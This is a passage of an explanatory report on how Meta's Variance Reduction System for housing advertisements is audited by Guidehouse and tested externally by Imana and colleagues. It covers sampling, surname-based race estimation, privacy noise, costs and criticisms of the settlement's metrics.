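For each advertisement, Meta gives Guidehouse a scrambled identifier, the dates, the eligible and actual impressions in each group, and the distance Meta calculated. Guidehouse recalculated every distance and then the coverage, and its coverage figures matched Meta's to the last decimal place.

This check would catch arithmetic mistakes. It can't show whether the counts are right, because Guidehouse has no records of individual users or impressions. Meta doesn't store the full eligible audience, which exists only briefly before Meta samples it.

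To test the earlier steps, Guidehouse created 10 million synthetic users, each with a surname, a sex and a postal area, and matched them with 10,000 synthetic housing advertisements. Meta ran this dataset through its own process, while Guidehouse did the same calculations separately and compared the results. The comparison can expose errors in Meta's method, but it can't show that the method received correct data for real advertisements.

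#### Sampling the eligible audience

Meta aims to sample 6,000 eligible users for each advertisement each day, or all of them if there are fewer. In the synthetic data, its samples had almost exactly the same mix of sexes and races as the full audience. Their effect on coverage varied more between reports. These figures are for race within 0.05:

| Report | Full eligible audience | Meta's samples | Guidehouse's samples |
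|---|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | 39.2% | 43.6% | 41.4% |
| October 2024 | 53.5% | 52.9% | 53.5% |

In the October 2023 report, sampling raised coverage by 4.4 percentage points for synthetic advertisements, while Meta beat the corresponding target for real advertisements by only 5.0 points. Sampling error usually increases measured distances, but it can also raise coverage if many advertisements lie just above the threshold, because it moves some of them below it. The synthetic advertisements may not have resembled the real ones, so the true effect could have been much smaller. Guidehouse still verified compliance, on the grounds that the agreement specifies a sample.

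While examining the results of the synthetic tests, Meta also found that its software was returning samples that were too small. According to the March 2024 report, only 89.8 per cent of samples in data from late November and December 2023 reached three quarters of the requested size. Meta introduced replacement software in January 2024.

Guidehouse treats 385 users as a large enough sample, because it gives a margin of error of 5 percentage points with 95 per cent confidence. For a group with half the audience, the calculation is:

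1.96 × √(0.5 × 0.5 / 385) ≈ 0.05

With 385 users, sampling error alone could make an advertisement with perfect delivery appear to be 5 points off, which is as large as the stricter threshold. With 6,000 users, the margin is about 1.3 points. The true margins are somewhat wider because people who see many advertisements count for more, which reduces the effective sample size. Fresh samples on later days may narrow the margins again.

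#### Estimating race from surname and postcode

Meta doesn't store its users' race. It estimates race with Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding (BISG), which combines the racial make-up of people who share a user's surname with that of the user's postal area.

Suppose 55 per cent of people with the user's surname are White, 40 per cent are African American and 5 per cent are in the "Other" group. The user lives in an area that is home to one in 20,000 of the country's White people, one in 5,000 of its African American people and one in 20,000 of the others. An African American person is four times as likely as anyone else to live there. BISG multiplies the surname shares by 1, 4 and 1, which gives 0.55, 1.60 and 0.05. It then divides each result by their sum, 2.20, which gives probabilities of 25 per cent White, 73 per cent African American and 2 per cent Other.

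Meta then assigns the person entirely to one group if that group's probability exceeds 50 per cent. This user therefore counts as African American, and a person with probabilities of 55 and 45 per cent counts only towards the more likely group. The fractional counting that Chen and colleagues proposed would preserve the uncertainty in these estimates.

As with group C earlier, wrong labels hide part of a real difference if the error rates are the same in both audiences. Suppose an eligible audience is half Black and half White, the actual audience is 62 per cent Black, and the classifier mislabels 15 per cent of each group. The measured Black share of the actual audience is 0.62 × 0.85 + 0.38 × 0.15 = 58.4 per cent, while the measured share of the eligible audience stays at 50 per cent. The measured distance is 0.084 instead of 0.12, so the advertisement is within the 0.10 limit when it should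 exceed it. If the error rates differ between the audiences, the measured distance can be too large or too small.

Guidehouse tested how much the 50 per cent cut-off matters by raising it to 60 per cent in the synthetic data. Without privacy noise, coverage within 0.05 fell from 53.5 to 52.2 per cent and coverage within 0.10 rose from 78.1 to 80.5 per cent. Guidehouse accepted 50 per cent because it is common practice in research and financial services. The test measured only how sensitive the results are to the cut-off, because it did not compare the estimates with users' actual race.

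#### Privacy noise

Meta adds random noise to the impression counts for each estimated race to prevent anyone from working out an individual's estimated race from the totals. This technique is called differential privacy. If the noise would make a count negative, Meta sets it to zero.

In the June 2023 report, the noise reduced coverage within 0.05 in the synthetic data from 54.2 to 32.9 per cent. Nearly a third of those advertisements were within one percentage point of the threshold, so small changes pushed many of them over it. In the October 2024 report, with new synthetic data, the noise raised coverage slightly, from 53.5 to 54.1 per cent. It could still change individual results a great deal, as with one synthetic advertisement whose distance ranged from 0.031 to 0.141 in 30 runs on the same data.

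Meta argued that the noise puts it at a disadvantage because it increases distances on average. Guidehouse agreed for the real data, because more advertisements were just below each threshold than just above it. Noise would therefore move more advertisements from passing to failing than the reverse. This evidence is indirect, since the distances Guidehouse examined already included the noise. The inference is still reasonable, because noise tends to blur such a concentration rather than create one.

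Imana and colleagues object that Meta hasn't explained what threat the noise guards against. BISG is public, so anyone who knows a person's surname and postcode can make the same estimate. They also write that Meta hasn't told the reviewer how strong its privacy guarantee is. Guidehouse states that the January 2023 agreement defines the noise parameters, so this second criticism may be mistaken.

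#### Missing impressions and worst cases

The calculation leaves out some impressions. Meta doesn't estimate race if it can't determine the user's postal area, if fewer than 100 adults live there, or if the advertisement's audience has fewer than ten people. The figures for sex exclude users who don't report their sex as male or female.

As a result, an advertisement can have different total impressions for sex and for race. From May to August 2024, the totals for actual impressions differed by more than 20 per cent in about 1.67 per cent of advertisements. Guidehouse recalculated coverage as if every advertisement with such a difference, in either actual or eligible impressions, or with too small a sample had failed both thresholds. Coverage for race within 0.10 fell from 83.8 to 83.0 per cent, still above the target of 80.1.

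Guidehouse calls this the maximum potential impact, but it isn't a strict maximum. Suppose Meta has no race estimate for 15 per cent of an advertisement's impressions. If those impressions all went to one group, and that group received 10 per cent of the rest, its true share is 23.5 per cent, which is 13.5 points above the measured 10 per cent. Guidehouse wouldn't have adjusted this advertisement, because 15 per cent is below its limit of 20 per cent. Guidehouse would also miss impressions with neither a known sex nor an estimated race, since they are absent from both totals.

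The adjustment for small samples affected about 0.01 per cent of advertisements, although 0.49 per cent had a sample of 385 or fewer users on at least one day. Many of these probably had small eligible audiences that Meta sampled almost completely, which leaves little sampling error. Counting all of them as failures would lower coverage by about another half a percentage point, and Meta would still have met the target.

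In the June 2024 report, Guidehouse also found that Meta had left out some housing advertisements that carried a second label, such as credit or employment. Meta still met every target when Guidehouse included them.

### Testing the system from outside

Imana and colleagues tested VRS without any data from Meta. They ran each advertisement twice, once labelled as housing, which turns VRS on, and once without the label. Meta requires real housing advertisements to carry the label, so they advertised other things. Two advertisements were for products with a stereotyped audience (a hair product and golf), two were for universities, and two were for insurance and financial products.

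The experimenters built the audiences from North Carolina voter records, which include race and sex. Each audience had 30,000 people, with equal numbers of Black men, Black women, White men and White women. Because Meta doesn't report viewers' race, the race tests used Black voters from some parts of the state and White voters from others, so that a viewer's location revealed their race. Each advertisement ran for 24 hours on a budget of $20 and received about 1,500 impressions. The experimenters tested each of six advertisements separately for race and sex, with three audiences for each test, which gave 36 pairs.

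The distance for race was above 0.10 in all 18 pairs without VRS. With VRS, it was below 0.10 in all 18 and below 0.05 in 15. VRS had a much smaller effect on the distance for sex, which was already below 0.05 in 15 of the 18 pairs without it.

Only Meta knows the eligible shares, so Imana and colleagues estimated them from the average delivery of the advertisements with VRS, which was 42 per cent to Black users and 58 per cent to White users. Because this baseline comes from those same advertisements, they are partly guaranteed to look close to it, and would have appeared to match even if VRS had steered them all to the same wrong mix. As a partial check, the researchers estimated that the people Meta had matched to real accounts were 43 per cent Black and 57 per cent White. That makes a large error in the baseline unlikely, although matched accounts aren't the same as eligible impressions.

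#### Fewer people for the same money

VRS reduced the average number of people an advertisement reached by 9.82 per cent, and the average cost of reaching 1,000 people rose by 12.02 per cent. These are nearly the same finding, because reaching 9.82 per cent fewer people on a fixed budget raises the cost per person by about 11 per cent.

Levelling down means bringing groups closer together by making one worse off without helping the other. In four of the six pairs for the hair product, both groups being compared had fewer viewers with VRS. The settlement allows this because it sets no minimum for total impressions or people reached.

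The experiments used small budgets, short campaigns and a single state. VRS took a few hours to have an effect, so the cost might be different for a housing advertisement that runs for weeks. The two versions in each pair went to different random audiences so that they wouldn't compete with each other, but this added some noise to each comparison.

Imana and colleagues then tried splitting the $20 equally among four separate campaigns for Black men, Black women, White men and White women. In most of the 36 comparisons with a single VRS campaign, this reached more people in each group at a lower cost. Most advertisers couldn't split budgets this way themselves, because they don't know the race of their audience, but Meta could do so using the estimates it already makes. Equal budgets don't guarantee equal impressions. Imana and colleagues present the method as evidence that VRS could be cheaper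 rather than as a finished replacement.

Meta has voluntarily extended VRS to employment and credit advertisements, which the settlement doesn't cover. Black users received 60 to 65 per cent of the hair advertisement's impressions when the experimenters gave it no label, 55 to 60 per cent when they labelled it as employment or credit, and 43 to 44 per cent when they labelled it as housing. The evidence is one advertisement shown to three audiences, but it suggests that Meta applies a looser standard where it isn't under a court order.

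### Criticisms of the terms

The settlement's metric counts impressions instead of people. If men and women make up equal shares of the eligible audience, and an advertisement appears once to each of 100 men and 100 times to a single woman, the distance for sex is zero. Imana and colleagues recommend measuring the number of people reached in each group. The department and Meta agreed to reduce differences in impressions, so Meta can comply fully without adopting this recommendation.

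Coverage also gives every advertisement the same weight, whether it has 1,000 impressions or a million. Imana and colleagues estimated the possible effect using about 33,000 US political advertisements from 2024, which had 1.3 billion impressions in total. The target for race allows Meta to miss the 0.10 threshold for 19 per cent of advertisements with more than 1,000 impressions. If those were the largest 19 per cent in this sample, they would account for 78.9 per cent of all impressions.

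The calculation shows what the terms would permit, and Imana and colleagues don't claim that Meta neglects large advertisements. Coverage in Guidehouse's figures is higher for advertisements with over 1,000 impressions than for all those with at least 300. That is some evidence against neglect, but larger advertisements also have less sampling noise, and the category ranges from 1,001 impressions to millions. Separate targets for different sizes would settle the question. Guidehouse has the impression counts, so it could also compare the sizes of the advertisements that pass and fail.

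Imana and colleagues' broadest criticism concerns the reviewer's access. Meta pays the reviewer, Guidehouse, and supplies all the real data Guidehouse sees. Guidehouse receives no data on costs. Imana and colleagues recommend that a reviewer also run test advertisements, as they did. With Meta's cooperation, the reviewer could then compare the known results of its own tests with the counts Meta reports for the same advertisements.
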